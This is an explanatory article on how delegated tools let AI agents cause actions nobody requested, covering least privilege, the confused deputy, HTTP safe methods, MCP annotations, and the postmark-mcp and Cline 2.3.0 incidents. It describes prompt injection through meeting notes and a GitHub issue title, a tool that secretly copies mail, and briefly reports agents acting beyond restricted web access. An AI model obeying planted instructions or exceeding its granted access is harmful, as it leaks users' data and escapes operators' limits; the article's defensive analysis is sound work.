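# Tools that do more than an AI agent asked: delegated actions and the limits of least privilege

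## Least privilege and what happens after a tool is called

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that searches a calendar, runs a command or sends an email. Many tools are delegated tools, which carry out a request with code, credentials or judgement outside the agent's control. For example, the code behind an email tool may run on someone else's server, use a credential that the agent never holds, and pass the message to a mail company with its own systems. A delegated tool can also do things that nobody requested, such as copying a message to an outsider or deleting a file that the task never mentioned.

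Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that limits damage by giving each part of a system only the permissions its job needs. Problems arise when an agent has one modest permission, but the service it lets the agent use has many.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists agent developers, software companies, a bank and independent open-source programmers among the publishers of these servers. The author of a mail tool may therefore have no connection to the company that made the agent or the one that delivers the mail.

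### One email, from the user to the mail service

Suppose a user types "email the meeting notes to Ana". In a common arrangement, the user has already connected a mail account, and the mail company has issued a token, a string used in place of the user's password. The token has a scope, which limits what actions it allows, on which resources and for how long. The MCP server keeps the token, and the language model doesn't need it.

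The agent calls a file tool to find the notes and a contacts tool to work out which Ana the user means. It then writes a call to send_email with an address, a subject and a body. The agent doesn't control what happens next. The tool's server reads the three fields and builds a request to the mail service. The server should copy the fields unchanged, but if it adds a second recipient, the request is still valid. The mail service checks that the token allows sending, stores a copy in the user's Sent folder, writes a log entry and passes the message to Ana's provider.

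| Party | Credential it holds | What it determines | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Login to the mail account | The task, and which tools to connect | The typed request |
| Agent | Access to the server's tools | Which file, which Ana, the wording of the call | Its own record of the call |
| MCP server | The mail token | The request to the mail service, and any other connection it opens | A short reply, such as "sent" |
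| Mail service | Keys to its own storage and delivery systems | Whether the token suffices, how to deliver, what to store | Only what the server passes on |

The last column matters most for detecting trouble. A server can return the same reply whether it sent one message or two. The agent could search the Sent folder, if it has a tool for that, but a copy sent over another connection would not appear there.

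The agent's own choices can also be manipulated, because a language model receives both the user's request and the meeting notes as text and can mistake a sentence in the notes for an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. They call it indirect when the content arrives inside a document, a web page, an email or a tool's reply. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, attribute this weakness to a failure to separate instructions from data. A meeting participant could exploit that failure by adding a line to the notes that tells AI assistants to forward the notes to an outside address.

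### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The reason is that a program cannot misuse a privilege it lacks, whether through a bug, an accident or an attack.

Least privilege gives clear advice about the agent. An agent that sends notes should be able to call send_email but not a tool that deletes mail, and to read the notes folder but not the payroll folder. An administrator can follow this advice fully and still leave the server with a token that can read and delete mail. The administrator should also apply the rule to the server and ask for a narrower token, if the mail company offers one. But even the narrowest useful token has to allow sending. Unless it also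 restricts the recipients, a server that has the token and the text of the notes can send them to anyone.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the missing protection confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A mail tool cannot fully satisfy that definition, because its job is to release the notes. The user needs the tool to release them only to Ana. A limit on the agent's call cannot guarantee this, because the server, not the agent, sends the mail.

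The standard example of a program that misuses its powers for somebody else comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used in a file named STAT in SYSX, so they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in that directory.

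The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The request to write to the file came from the compiler, which had a licence to write there, so the operating system allowed it and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file there, and the staff would have to revise the compiler whenever they added another. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it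 was using for a given write. This makes it a confused deputy, a program that others can lead into using its own powers for someone who lacks them.

Least privilege would have reduced the damage in this case without removing the fault. The compiler needed its licence only to write to STAT, but the licence covered the whole directory. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing records. Hardy also warns that STAT itself needs protection. A user could have named STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics even if writing to STAT had been its only extra permission.

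Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before each write. Some applications soon needed more than two, and programs needed authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for BILL cannot pass BILL as the output file. The compiler keeps its own ticket for STAT and uses it only for statistics.

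A programmer can easily build Hardy's fault into a mail tool by letting send_email accept the name of a file to attach and having the server open that file under its own account. An agent that cannot open the payroll folder can then name a payroll file in the attachment field, and the server will fetch and send it. If the tool instead requires the agent to supply the file's contents, the agent can no longer send payroll files this way, because it cannot read them.

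### Permission and authority

Hardy's user had no permission to write to BILL but still destroyed its contents. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission from authority, adapting the terms from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder. A program's permissions determine which actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority covers the effects it may cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, a program named Alice may read a password file, and another named Bob may not. If Alice may communicate with Bob, and Alice's code sends Bob copies of the text, then Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission.

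The email example shows how far the two can differ. The agent's set of permissions, P, has one member:

P = {call send_email}

The server's token allows sending, reading and deleting mail, and the server can open connections to other machines. Consider five possible effects:

- a: Ana receives the notes.
- b: some other address receives a message that the agent wrote.
- c: a copy appears in the Sent folder.
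- d: an old message disappears from the mailbox.
- e: the tool's author receives a message that the agent addressed only to other people.

If the server's code does only what its description promises, the agent's authority is A = {a, b, c}. One permission already yields these three kinds of effect, and b covers sending any text the agent can write to any address. The server can produce the effects S = {a, b, c, d, e}, which adds d and e. The agent could write to the tool's author openly by putting the author's address in the call, but that is a case of b. The agent can't use a call to delete an old message or to send the author a message that the call addresses only to other people. The server could do either on its own, using the token it holds and the text it received, even a week after the call.

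Now suppose the author publishes an update that copies every outgoing message to the author's address, as happened with the email package postmark-mcp. P has not changed, but A has become {a, b, c, e}, and the agent can no longer send an email without the author receiving a copy. Anyone who reviews only the agent's permissions will find the same single entry before and after the update.

Alan Karp pointed out this property in August 2026 on cap-talk, a mailing list about capabilities. Nicol (2026) had opened the discussion in *Permity* by proposing to merge the words "permission" and "authority", on the view that permission is a social matter of policy and authority is a mechanical one. Karp disagreed. He uses "permission" to mean the ability to invoke something and "authority" to mean the effects of invoking it, so authority changes when the invoked object changes its behaviour. In his example,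 only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page, yet anyone who requests the page has the authority to see the file's contents. A security reviewer who looked only at permissions would conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

Another participant, Matt Rice, objected that "authority" sounds like approval and that "ability" would confuse people less. He is probably right about ordinary English, but in the technical sense authority includes effects that nobody approved. That is why Mark Miller could describe the confused deputy in Nicol's thread as one of many bugs of excess authority.

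The authority a cautious user should assume an agent has depends on what the user knows about the code. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a bound based only on the arrangement of permissions from a tighter one that also takes the programs' behaviour into account. A user who knows only the arrangement has to allow for everything in S and whatever the mail service could do. Someone who has read the server's code can reduce this to {a, b, c}, but only for the version they read. An update may invalidate this tighter bound, but not the looser one.

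Miller and Shapiro also point out that the 1975 principle doesn't make clear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they write that there is "an enormous difference between the two". The agent in the example satisfies least permission, because it has only one permission and needs it to do its job. But it has far more authority than the task required, because it can write to anyone and the task concerned only Ana.

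Two Unix commands show where excess authority comes from. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" copies one file to another. The program cp receives two names, and because it must be able to open any files the user might name, it runs with the user's power over the entire file system. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result. Here the shell, the program that interprets the user's typing, opens both files and passes the open connections to cat, which needs nothing else to do the job. Nobody can reduce cp's authority while it works from names, but passing it open connections instead would make the reduction possible. For a mail tool, the equivalent would be a connection that can reach only Ana, instead of a general mail token and an address field.

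Programmers seldom follow least privilege. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) attributes this to the common practice of granting excess authority for the sake of functionality. For example, a server's author who uses a broad token will not have to replace it when adding the next feature.

### Unrequested actions and where they come from

A downstream action is anything a tool does, or causes another service to do, after it receives a call. An unrequested action is a downstream action that the user did not ask for in the task and the agent did not ask for in the call. Unrequested actions have four main sources, and which safeguard would help depends on the source.

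1. A side effect that the caller overlooked. The documentation for send_email states that the tool adds each new recipient to a shared address book, and neither the user nor the agent took this into account. A closer reading would have prevented the surprise.
2. Behaviour hidden in the tool. The documentation does not mention that the code copies each message to its author. An inspection of the code could reveal this, and a block on the server's other connections might stop it.
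3. A tool or agent that a third party steers. The mail tool contains a language model that shortens long messages, and a line in the notes induces that model to forward them elsewhere. The tool's author may be entirely honest.
4. A credential wider than its holder knew. The user believes that the token only sends mail. It also deletes mail, and a faulty clean-up routine in the server empties the archive. A narrower token would have made the fault harmless.

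These sources can combine. A wide credential only makes an action possible; in this case, the faulty routine caused it.

Under this definition, a prompt injection that steers the user's own agent is strictly a corrupted request, because the agent writes the stranger's address into the call and so requests the extra email, even though the user did not. A check on the call could find that address. If the steering happens inside the tool, after the call, the call contains nothing wrong for the check to find. In a chain of agents, an action can result from a corrupted request and still be one the first agent never requested. This happens when the first agent asks a second for help and planted text steers the second into calling a third.

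Hardy's compiler falls outside the definition too, because the user asked for output in BILL and got it, despite having no right to ask. A confused deputy does what its caller wants with powers the caller should not command, while an unrequested action may surprise the caller. Both problems arise because the tool has powers of its own, so a review of the caller's permissions will miss them.

Two everyday cases test the definition. In the first, the mail service keeps a log that neither the user nor the agent mentioned. A request should be read as covering the steps the job needs, because otherwise every email would involve an unrequested action and the term would be useless. A mail service has to record where a message went to retry a failed delivery or report a bounce, so the request for delivery covers that record. It does not cover keeping the full text of the notes for years so that the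 company can study its customers. Deciding how much logging the request covers therefore takes a judgement about what delivery requires.

In the second case, an agent books a dentist's appointment and the booking tool also adds an entry to the user's calendar, which the booking does not require. If the agent set an option labelled "add to calendar", it requested the entry. If the tool adds entries regardless, the action is unrequested, even if the documentation mentions it. Documentation only makes the action an overlooked side effect instead of hidden behaviour. Most people would welcome the entry, but someone who had booked a psychiatrist might not if colleagues could read the calendar. Whether an action was unrequested is therefore a separate question from whether it did harm, and a safeguard that blocks every unrequested action will block some welcome ones.

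Security researchers already list parts of this problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include excessive privileges, untrusted tool outputs and the "cross-tool confused deputy" under tool and agent execution. They checked their categories against several practitioner lists, including the Top 10 risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

### How many tools can change things

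Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. To check the sorting, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time.

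| Class of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers publish more tools that read than tools that act, but they download more of the tools that act. The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the starting share as 24%.) The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. In the same period, the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578. Many of these are for cryptocurrencies, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse.

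General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code the agent writes, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved servers that can act. Nobody could write out the set A for such a tool, as one can for send_email, because the tool's effects include whatever any website or program does in response.

The download figures cover only the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to download records. They count installations and don't measure how often an agent then calls a tool, and the calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. They also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what companies run every day.

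The three classes also don't cover a tool's hidden or indirect effects, because they describe its direct impact and the study drew its tools from servers whose README files or descriptions define them clearly. A mail tool that secretly copies messages would count as an ordinary action tool. A tool that fetches web pages would count as a perception tool, even though the website may treat the visit as a confirmation or a cancellation.

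## Web prefetchers and mail scanners that triggered actions by following links

Software that follows links was triggering unwanted actions long before AI agents existed. In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a Windows program meant to make pages load faster. It worked as a proxy, relaying traffic between the user's browser and websites. While the user read one page, the program prefetched some of the linked pages, downloading them in advance so that they would appear at once if the user clicked.

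That week several customers of the software company 37signals reported that their pages in Backpack, its online organiser, were disappearing. The company explained on its blog, in *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005), that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including links such as "delete this".

A delete link in such an application was an ordinary web address, and opening the address deleted the item. Developers relied on the login page to keep out search engines' link-following programs. But the accelerator ran on the user's own computer and sent the session data that identified the user as logged in, so its requests looked like clicks from the account's owner. Many applications also had a browser script that displayed "Are you sure?" when a person clicked a delete link, but the accelerator requested the link's address without running the script.

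Readers of the post reported similar problems. One had lost sales leads from a company database, and another could not use his webmail because the accelerator kept fetching the sign-out link. Others tried the program on pages with delete links and lost nothing, probably because it fetched only some links. Two testers saw it fetch links that the mouse hovered over, and another reader reported that Marissa Mayer of Google had said it skipped addresses containing a question mark. That could explain the mixed results, because it would have skipped a link like "page?do=delete" but could have fetched "page/delete". One reader suggested instead that Google's servers might have shown some users pages stored for other people, and that those users might have clicked the delete links themselves. 37signals published no logs that would show which explanation was right, but several readers saw the accelerator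 fetch ordinary links.

37signals stopped the deletions by refusing the prefetches. The accelerator labeled each prefetch request, so a site could answer any labeled request with an error. As one reader objected, the delete links were unchanged, and the next program that followed links might not label its requests.

Google's response is harder to trace. A comment signed "Google" announced a fix on 6 May, but nothing confirms that Google wrote it. Within days the company withdrew the download, and a reader quoted its explanation that the program had reached its "maximum capacity of users". By 25 October, *Google Web Accelerator* (inforequest, 2005), a message to WordPress developers, discussed a "new" version. In *Google at it again*, the developer Ian Bicking complained that a later release had made the problems worse. Google stopped developing the program in early 2008, according to Labnol's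 *Google Chrome Gets a Web Accelerator*.

### What HTTP means by a safe request

Developers argued about who was to blame, and the dispute centered on HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange requests and replies. Every HTTP request has a method. Following a link sends a GET request, which is meant for retrieving a page, while submitting a form usually sends a POST request, which gives the site data to process. Under the version of the standard then in force, GET "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval".

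David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals read "SHOULD NOT" as advice that developers could depart from for a good reason, and many had thought a login page was reason enough. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, supported this reading by citing the internet standards' definition of the phrase. Bicking added that the Mozilla browser already prefetched pages without trouble because it limited prefetching almost entirely to links that a site's author had marked for it.

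Henri Sivonen took the opposite view on a web standards mailing list. He thought the delete links were plainly wrong under HTTP and that Google could follow them without being responsible for the results. He also thought users had good reason to expect a link to be harmless and a button to do something. Under his rule, a developer at least knows what to fix. But the people who lost pages had broken no rule, and few could have known which HTTP method a link used.

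Under the current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), a method is safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client, the program making the request, "does not request, and does not expect" any change on the server. GET is safe, but POST is not. Several people in the 2005 argument confused safety with idempotence. A method is idempotent if repeating a request has the same intended effect as making it once. HTTP's DELETE method is idempotent, because deleting a page twice leaves the same result as deleting it once, but it is not safe.

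The definition of a safe method covers only what the client asks for, so a safe request can still have side effects. Fielding gives the examples of server logs and advertisements. Most servers log every request, which may eventually fill the storage and crash the server, and opening an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Both requests still count as safe because the client did not ask for the log entry or the charge and is not accountable for them.

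The site owner is mainly responsible for preventing harm. Client software should distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones, so that a user learns of an unsafe action before requesting it. The owner of a site with an address such as "page?do=delete" must disable the deletion when the request arrives by a safe method. This requirement is a "MUST", so it does not allow Heinemeier Hansson's exception. These rules are meant to let search engines and prefetchers follow links without risking harm.

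By this standard, the accelerator was allowed to fetch the links, and the applications were at fault. But the standard protects users only when site owners follow it, and a client cannot determine this from a link's address.

### When the caller wants the side effect

The client is exempt only if it does not expect a change. Suppose a hotel's website cancels a booking whenever anyone opens the cancellation link. A search engine indexing the site expects only a page, while a guest who wants to cancel expects the cancellation, but both send the same GET request. The hotel has neglected its duty in either case, but the exemption covers only the search engine. The hotel's server cannot tell the two apart because it receives only the request. Kyle Rose (2017) pointed out to the HTTP working group that, under the standard, the client alone must judge whether it expects a change.

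The division is weaker still when someone deliberately uses an intermediary for what it will do. Nik Cubrilovic, a reader of the 37signals post, pointed out that a person could publish a page of links that delete other people's entries, then wait for an accelerator to fetch them. The page's author has no login to those accounts and never contacts the sites that hold them. A visitor's accelerator sends the requests using the visitor's session, which makes it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

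In that case the visitor and the accelerator expect only retrieval, so HTTP's exemption covers them. The site owner should still have disabled deletion by GET. The page's author is neither the client nor the site owner, so the standard assigns the author no duty, even though only the author wanted the deletion. HTTP's division of responsibility therefore still identifies who has to repair the site, but it cannot excuse a caller who picked an intermediary to get the effect.

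What the intermediary's operator knows also matters. In early May 2005, Google could plausibly have expected its prefetches only to retrieve pages. If Bicking was right about the later release, Google could no longer plausibly expect that, because developers had already complained publicly about deleted data.

### Unsubscribe links and RFC 8058

Mail scanners caused a similar problem without anyone's login. Messages to a mailing list often include a List-Unsubscribe header, which can give mail software a web address for leaving the list. Anti-spam software often fetches every address in a message's headers automatically. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that the sender had no mechanical way to tell such a fetch from a reader's click. If opening the address was enough to unsubscribe, the scanner removed people who had not asked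 to leave.

The scanner could do this because the address identified the list and the subscriber and, like one of Hardy's capabilities, worked for anyone who held it.

Senders first responded by adding a confirmation page with a button that a scanner would not press. This stopped the accidental removals, but leaving a list now took more than one click. Readers who found this tiresome could report the message as junk instead, which made the sender's later mail less likely to reach inboxes. Some mail companies also wanted to unsubscribe users who reported a message as junk, but their software would have had to interpret a different confirmation page for every sender.

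Levine and Herkula's standard, RFC 8058, keeps the same web address and uses the HTTP method to separate the two cases:

1. The sender puts the unsubscribe address in one header and adds a second header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, which must contain the text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". A digital signature covers both headers, so the receiving system can detect tampering.
2. A scanner fetches the address with GET. The sender's server returns a confirmation page and leaves the subscription alone.
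3. The reader presses an unsubscribe button in the mail program. With that consent, the mail system sends a POST request to the same address, with the fixed text as its content.
4. The server recognises the POST request, checks a hard-to-forge identifier in the address and removes the subscriber without asking again.

A reader who opens the address by hand also sends a GET request, so the server cannot tell that reader from a scanner and has to show the confirmation page to both. A scanner that only follows addresses does not send the POST request, because it would have to read the second header and build the request from it. The standard also forbids the receiving system from sending the POST request without the user's consent.

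Several smaller rules protect this distinction. The server must not redirect the POST request, partly because many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GET requests. The request must not carry cookies or login details, so it cannot use the user's logged-in session as the accelerator did. Because the request's content is a single fixed text, a spammer cannot use the header to fill in an arbitrary form on someone else's website.

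The Certified Senders Alliance's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017) lists an end to accidental unsubscribes as the standard's first benefit. That holds as long as senders stop unsubscribing people on GET requests and scanners do not start sending POST requests. A POST request does not prove that a person made a decision. Levine and Herkula do not specify when or how the mail system obtains consent, and one of their intended uses is to automatically unsubscribe abandoned mailboxes, where no user is present. They also give no count of accidental unsubscribes, so the size of the original problem is unclear.

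### What read-only web access leaves open

An operator may give an agent read-only web access, for example by allowing it to send only GET requests. This limits what the agent can send, but not what the receiving service does in response, so the agent can still trigger actions that go well beyond reading.

An agent that browses with the user's login has the same problem as the accelerator, because opening a link can delete something if the site performs deletions on GET requests. The operator can reduce this risk by having the agent fetch pages without the user's session. That would not have helped with the unsubscribe links, which worked for anyone who had the URL. An agent that reads a user's inbox will find many such links, for cancelling bookings or confirming registrations, and it might open one to find out what the message is about.

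Unlike the accelerator, an agent can also read a link's label and open the link because of the action the label describes. In that case the agent expects the change, so HTTP's exemption no longer applies. A filter that allows only GET will still pass the request, because it is identical to one from a client that expects no change.

An egress allowlist limits the destinations a program may contact. It can restrict an agent's connection to an online service, but not the connections that service then makes. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested with restricted web access had still caused actions through outside services.

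Site owners could prevent many of the actions triggered by following links if they required POST requests for every change, but an agent's operator cannot make them do so. When the agent doesn't need the current version of a page, the operator can give it a stored copy. Opening the copy sends no request to the website, so it cannot trigger an action there.

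## Two packages with hidden behaviour: postmark-mcp and Cline 2.3.0

In September 2025, and again in February 2026 with a different package, somebody added one line to a program that people already used. Each line did something that no description mentioned. The users had no warning, whereas anyone who looked at the pages that Google's accelerator prefetched could see the delete links.

Both programs came from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. A package is a bundle of code that people can install, and usually update, with one command.

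### An email server that added a recipient

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other companies' software, wrote an MCP server that lets agents send mail through its service. It shared the source code on GitHub, and an independent developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later. That version blind-copied the full text of every message to an outside address, which the other recipients could not see.

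The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The first fifteen versions had only sent mail. The developer gave no explanation when Koi asked for one, but deleted the package from npm. People who had already installed it still had their mail copied by their servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the release.

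Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package, that its own service remained secure, and that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. A developer who searched npm for Postmark's server could therefore have found the imitation but no genuine version to compare it with.

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. These figures are consistent if the package was available for little more than a week, as the dates suggest. Both are download counts, which can include repeat installations by one user, and the total may include clean versions.

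Koi's figures for victims are estimates based on one count, the 1,500 weekly downloads. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use and counted each as one organisation, which gives 300. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi openly presents this as a guess. Neither Koi nor Postmark has published how many messages the address received.

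Koi also says that developers had recommended the tool to their teams and come to rely on it every day. By The Hacker News's dates, they had about two days to do so before the copying began. Postmark says an impostor built up trust over fifteen releases and then exploited that trust. That account fits the short period better than Koi's suggestion that an honest developer changed his mind, but the dates don't prove what the motive was.

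### Why the agent could not notice

An MCP tool exposes to an agent its name, its description, the inputs it accepts and the replies it returns. The added line changed none of these. The reply reporting success was still true, because the intended recipient got the message.

A narrower token would have helped only if it restricted the recipients. Limiting the server's network connections would not have stopped the copy, because the server only had to contact Postmark to send it.

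The extra recipient appeared in the mail logs because it was part of the request to the mail service, so Koi advised users to search their logs for the outside domain. An agent with a tool for reading those logs could have made the same search, but nothing in the task or the reply gave it a reason to.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP has no built-in way for a client (the program that connects an agent to its servers) to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. Some clients run the latest version automatically. The catalogue also notes that clients do not store hashes of the tool definitions they have approved. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes, so it would reveal a rewritten description. It would not have revealed the change to postmark-mcp, because the tool's definition stayed the same. To detect that change,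 the client would have needed a hash of the code.

### What tool annotations are good for

MCP servers can attach annotations to their tools. These are labels that a client can read without having to interpret the description, and four of them concern a tool's effects:

- readOnlyHint: whether the tool leaves everything outside the agent unchanged.
- destructiveHint: whether its changes can delete or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding to it.
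- idempotentHint: whether repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect.
- openWorldHint: whether the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites.

A tool's author writes both its annotations and its code, and MCP does not check that they match. Someone who hides a deletion in the code can also annotate the tool as read-only. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

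That rule would not have protected the users of postmark-mcp, who trusted the server, and neither would honest labels. A tool that sends email changes something and deals with outside parties whether it sends one copy or two, so the labels from earlier versions could still be accurate in version 1.0.16. None of the four hints can specify that a tool writes only to the recipients the agent names.

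Annotations are more useful against mistakes by the agent. If an honest author labels a tool destructive, the client can ask the user to confirm each call. The client can safely do this even when it doesn't know the author, because a false label leads only to an unnecessary question. But it should not skip confirmation just because an unknown author has labelled a tool read-only.

This works only if the client reads the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how servers and clients handle destructive tools, reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI, a client, uses these annotations and LangChain's MCP adapters do not. If a server relies only on its label and the client ignores it, nobody asks the user to confirm. A server can also send the user a question through the client. The study has a separate category for servers that carry out the action anyway when the client cannot display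 the question.

Many developers leave out the optional safety annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135 and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client, and 58.8% of the tools lacked the annotations. In a hand-picked set of servers, 41.5% of tools lacked them, so studies of well-known servers probably make the annotations look more common than they are.

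*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted labels on 98,291 tools from remote servers in July 2026. It found destructiveHint on 65.8% of them, but the hint has no meaning on a tool that is also labelled read-only, and 52.8% of all tools had both labels. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint value that a client could use, and only 3.1% were labelled as destructive. One publisher's tools strongly affect these figures. Without them, the share of tools with both labels falls to 26.0%.

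### Comparing descriptions with code

Those counts record what developers declared, and no tools were called during the census to check whether the labels were true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They did not examine annotations, but descriptions raise the same problem because they are also developers' own claims.

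Their sample was 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They built a program, DCIChecker, that examines each tool in four steps:

1. It collects the tool's name, inputs and description, which is everything the agent's language model can see.
2. It gathers the tool's code and the functions that code calls, up to three levels deep, and notes sensitive operations such as network requests. It does not run the code.
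3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code agree, and separately whether they disagree.
4. If the two answers differ, it gives the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

The double question addresses language models' tendency to go along with a question's wording. On real tools that the researchers had checked by hand, asking only whether the description and code agreed caught 47% of the mismatches, while asking only whether they disagreed caught all of them. About a fifth of the alarms from the second question were false.

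DCIChecker found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the sample. Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

Most of these mismatches would not cause an unrequested action. In the most common type, which made up 35.4% of mismatches, the tool did less than its author had advertised. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools (2.5% of the sample). One tool, described as converting PDF files locally, uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as saving code to a file, also changed the file's permissions. Some mismatches in the other categories were just as serious. The description of one tool for placing orders on an exchange mentioned a confirmation step, but the code placed the order without one.

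The researchers don't claim that these tools' developers meant to deceive anyone. A description can become false because a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the text.

To measure DCIChecker's error rate, they drew 200 tools that it had passed and 200 that it had flagged. Two of them labelled each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, from which they calculate that DCIChecker catches 97.5% of mismatches. That figure is too high for the full sample, because flagged tools made up half of the test but only about a ninth of the tools with descriptions. In the test, 5 of the 200 passed tools, or 2.5%, were mismatched. At that rate, about 380 of the 15,123 tools that DCIChecker passed in the full sample would be mismatched. The true share of mismatched tools would then be near 13% of those with descriptions, instead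 of the reported 11.2%, and DCIChecker would have caught roughly 83% of them. This correction is rough because it rests on five missed cases.

A checker of this kind might well have caught the extra line in postmark-mcp. DCIChecker detected all 40 undisclosed data transfers that the researchers planted in test tools, but they built it for Python, and postmark-mcp was written in JavaScript. A user would also have had to repeat the check on version 1.0.16 before installing it, because a check of any earlier version would have found nothing wrong. If a server runs on its author's machines, the user may have no code to check.

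### A coding agent that installed another agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can add to a code editor or install from npm as a command-line program. On 17 February 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program without authorisation. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), reports that the release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which is a command that npm runs automatically when a user installs a package. The script installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent designed to run on a user's machine with access to the terminal and the whole disk.

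Cline itself worked as before, and its main program file was identical to the previous version's, but installing the package from npm also installed a second agent.

Rizwan describes a weakness in Cline's own development process through which an attacker could have obtained the power to publish:

1. In December 2025 Cline set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that people posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands.
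2. Through prompt injection, an attacker could use a report's title to make the agent run the attacker's code.
3. The sorting job shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. (A build cache stores files so that later builds run faster.) The attacker's code could replace the genuine files in the cache with altered ones.
4. The nightly job would load the altered files and run them, which would give the attacker access to the tokens Cline used for publishing.
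5. With the npm token, the attacker could publish a release under Cline's name.

The sorting job could read the repository and write to the problem reports, but it could not change Cline's source code. A reviewer who looked only at those permissions might have approved it. But its authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, extended to Cline's releases, because another job with far greater powers relied on the files in the cache. The token also allowed more than the nightly job needed. Cline published test releases and finished releases under the same npm package, so a token for one could publish the other.

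The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and describes it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He reports testing the first steps on a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic account. In that test, the sorting agent installed a package, and the package's install script then ran. The model issued only the install command and had no chance to read the script first. An install command is therefore itself a delegated tool, and an agent that may install packages can run whatever code their install scripts contain.

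Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After he made it public on 9 February, Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. An npm management page then showed no active tokens, so Cline believed the job was complete. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials, and he passed the message on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, but six days later someone used the one it had missed.

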